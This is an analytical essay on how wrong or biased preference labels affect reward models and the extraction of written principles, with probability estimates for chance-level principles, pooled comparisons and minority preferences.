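Reward models have performed well in experiments where researchers flipped a share of the labels before training. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found little effect on accuracy until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on RewardBench, close to its result without added noise.

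The robustness of reward models to labelling errors may not carry over to principle extraction. A reward model can average out errors over tens of thousands of comparisons, while Findeis and colleagues often worked with 65.

The closest experiment to the missing test of principle extraction with flipped labels is in *PaTaRM* (2025), which trains a reward model that writes and applies rubrics. With 10% to 20% of labels flipped, its peak score was higher than with clean labels. The paper suggests that mild noise stops the model from relying on superficial patterns. With 50% flipped, an ordinary reward model fell to chance and PaTaRM did much better. Labels flipped at that rate carry no information, so PaTaRM's remaining accuracy must have come from elsewhere, most likely the LLM's earlier training. The same could happen when testing principle extraction, so the test would need a judge without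 a constitution as a baseline.

### Luck in choosing the best principles

Bottom-up methods have an advantage when some labels are wrong, because an LLM has to think of a good principle only once. If brevity decided three comparisons and 25% of labels are wrong, the chance that all three labels are wrong is only 1.6%. But these methods also produce many bad principles, and some of them will do well by luck.

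Suppose we test 100 useless, independent principles on 65 comparisons. Each has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of 6.2 percentage points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best useless principle should score about

$$0.5+2.51\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{65}}\approx0.66.$$

A principle with a true accuracy of 70% would reach that score about four times in five with clean labels, but only about one time in five if 25% of the labels were wrong. With that many wrong labels, the algorithm would usually rank a useless principle first.

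Real principles overlap, which reduces the problem. If the 100 principles were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the best would score about 60%. More data also helps. With 324 comparisons, the best of 100 useless principles would score about 57%, below the 60% expected of the good one.

The fewer comparisons a principle applies to, the more easily it can score well by chance. The 30 ICAI principles that Clifford and colleagues selected for DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval averaged 88.0% accuracy in training and 59.4% on the test data. The median principle applied to 0.4% of the training comparisons, or about two of 520, and a principle that does no better than chance would get both right a quarter of the time.

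The ICAI algorithm's filter mattered a lot in the ablation, but it can't remove principles that score well by luck on the comparisons it uses. Testing the remaining principles on new comparisons can remove them, because a useless principle should fall back to about 50%, while the 70% principle should stay near 60%.

### Pooling comparisons before writing

A bottom-up method pools evidence when it tests principles, whereas a cluster-first method does so when it writes them. If the comparisons in a group all follow one principle and a quarter of the labels are wrong, the chance that at least two of three labels are right is

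$$0.75^3+3\times0.75^2\times0.25\approx0.84.$$

If each comparison's label is right 75% of the time, the chance that at least six labels in a group of ten are right is 92%. An LLM that reads the whole group is therefore more likely to identify the true pattern than one that reads a single comparison.

This advantage shrinks quickly when a cluster contains unrelated comparisons. Suppose only half the comparisons in a large cluster follow the principle, and the labels of the rest are as likely to contradict it as to support it. A comparison drawn from the cluster then supports the principle with probability $0.5\times0.75+0.5\times0.5=0.625$. The chance that at least six of ten comparisons support it drops from 92% to 69%. In another 18% of such groups, the labels split five to five. Topic-based clusters, like those Kostolansky found, could easily be this mixed.

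In small groups, the advantage can disappear completely. The best triplets of Henneking and Beger had a purity of at least two thirds. If two comparisons follow the principle and the third is unrelated, the chance that at least two labels support it is

$$(1-e)^2+2e(1-e)\times\tfrac12=1-e.$$

That equals the chance that a single label is right, whatever the error rate. Such a triplet may still discourage principles about hot sauce, but it does not protect against wrong labels.

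Reading ten comparisons together doesn't rule out luck either. A useless principle fits at least eight of ten labels 5.5% of the time. If an LLM considers 20 unrelated differences between the responses, there is a 68% chance that at least one will fit that well. Cluster-first methods therefore need held-out tests too.

These figures also assume that the grouping doesn't depend on the labels. In Kostolansky's subtraction format it does, so k-means could put the mislabelled pairs in their own cluster. If everyone preferred shorter responses but a quarter of the labels were wrong, "choose the longer response" could score 100% in such a cluster and only 25% on the whole dataset. A filter that uses the whole dataset, which Improved 2 seems to keep, would discard that principle.

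Bottom-up methods can mix up opposites in a different way. Blair and colleagues found that embeddings often place texts with similar words but opposite opinions close together. K-means might therefore put "select the more detailed response" and "select the less detailed response" in the same cluster. If a quarter of the principles in that cluster came from wrong labels, picking one at random would give the wrong direction a quarter of the time. As with the hot sauce principle, the filter would run too late to recover the right one.

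### Biases that annotators share

Pooling labels removes errors only when they point in different directions. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web addresses, even though their instructions said that lying isn't helpful. If 60% of annotators were misled by such links, the majority of three would be wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. More data would therefore strengthen the false conclusion that people want these links.

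Held-out tests would not catch a labelling bias towards responses with links, because the new comparisons would contain the same bias. A principle favouring those responses would correctly describe the labels. A person reading the constitution could notice the principle and object to it, but an LLM might describe the same pattern as "select the response that cites its sources", which sounds desirable.

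AI-generated labels probably have more consistent error and less random noise. In *AlpacaFarm*, a single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for repeated labels from GPT-4. But both the crowdworkers and the AI annotators used in their place preferred longer responses. Pooling labels can do little to correct errors that are consistent across them.

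### Principles that only a minority follows

In the simplified model, if each comparison has one label and no record of who gave it, nobody can tell a dataset where 25% of labels are wrong from one where 25% of annotators want the opposite of what the others want. Taking the majority of several labels removes both the errors and the minority's preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that in 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, each response had an annotator who strongly preferred it. Reward models trained on these data still tended to predict a clear winner.

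Both orders also easily lose principles that apply to few comparisons, but at different stages. Suppose one principle decides 5% of 1,000 comparisons, and these are spread evenly over the clusters. Only 9% of groups of ten would contain two or more of them, so a cluster-first method would probably never propose the principle. A bottom-up method would process all 50, about 37 of them with the right label, and would very likely propose it. Merging might then absorb it into a more common principle, and otherwise a coverage threshold of 10% would discard it.

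Lowering a threshold is easy, but wrong labels make it risky. If the rare principle has a true accuracy of 90%, wrong labels would make it appear to have 70%, while the best of 400 useless principles that each apply to 50 comparisons would score about 71% by luck. The rare principle would stand out if the labels were clean, but with noisy labels it would have to be tested again, which would take roughly another 1,000 comparisons to find 50 more to which it applies.

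Another option is to extract principles separately for each person or group, as Findeis and colleagues did for two Chatbot Arena users. This keeps a minority from being outvoted, but it leaves much less data for each constitution. One of those users had made only 12 choices, and the best of 100 useless principles would match about ten of them by chance.
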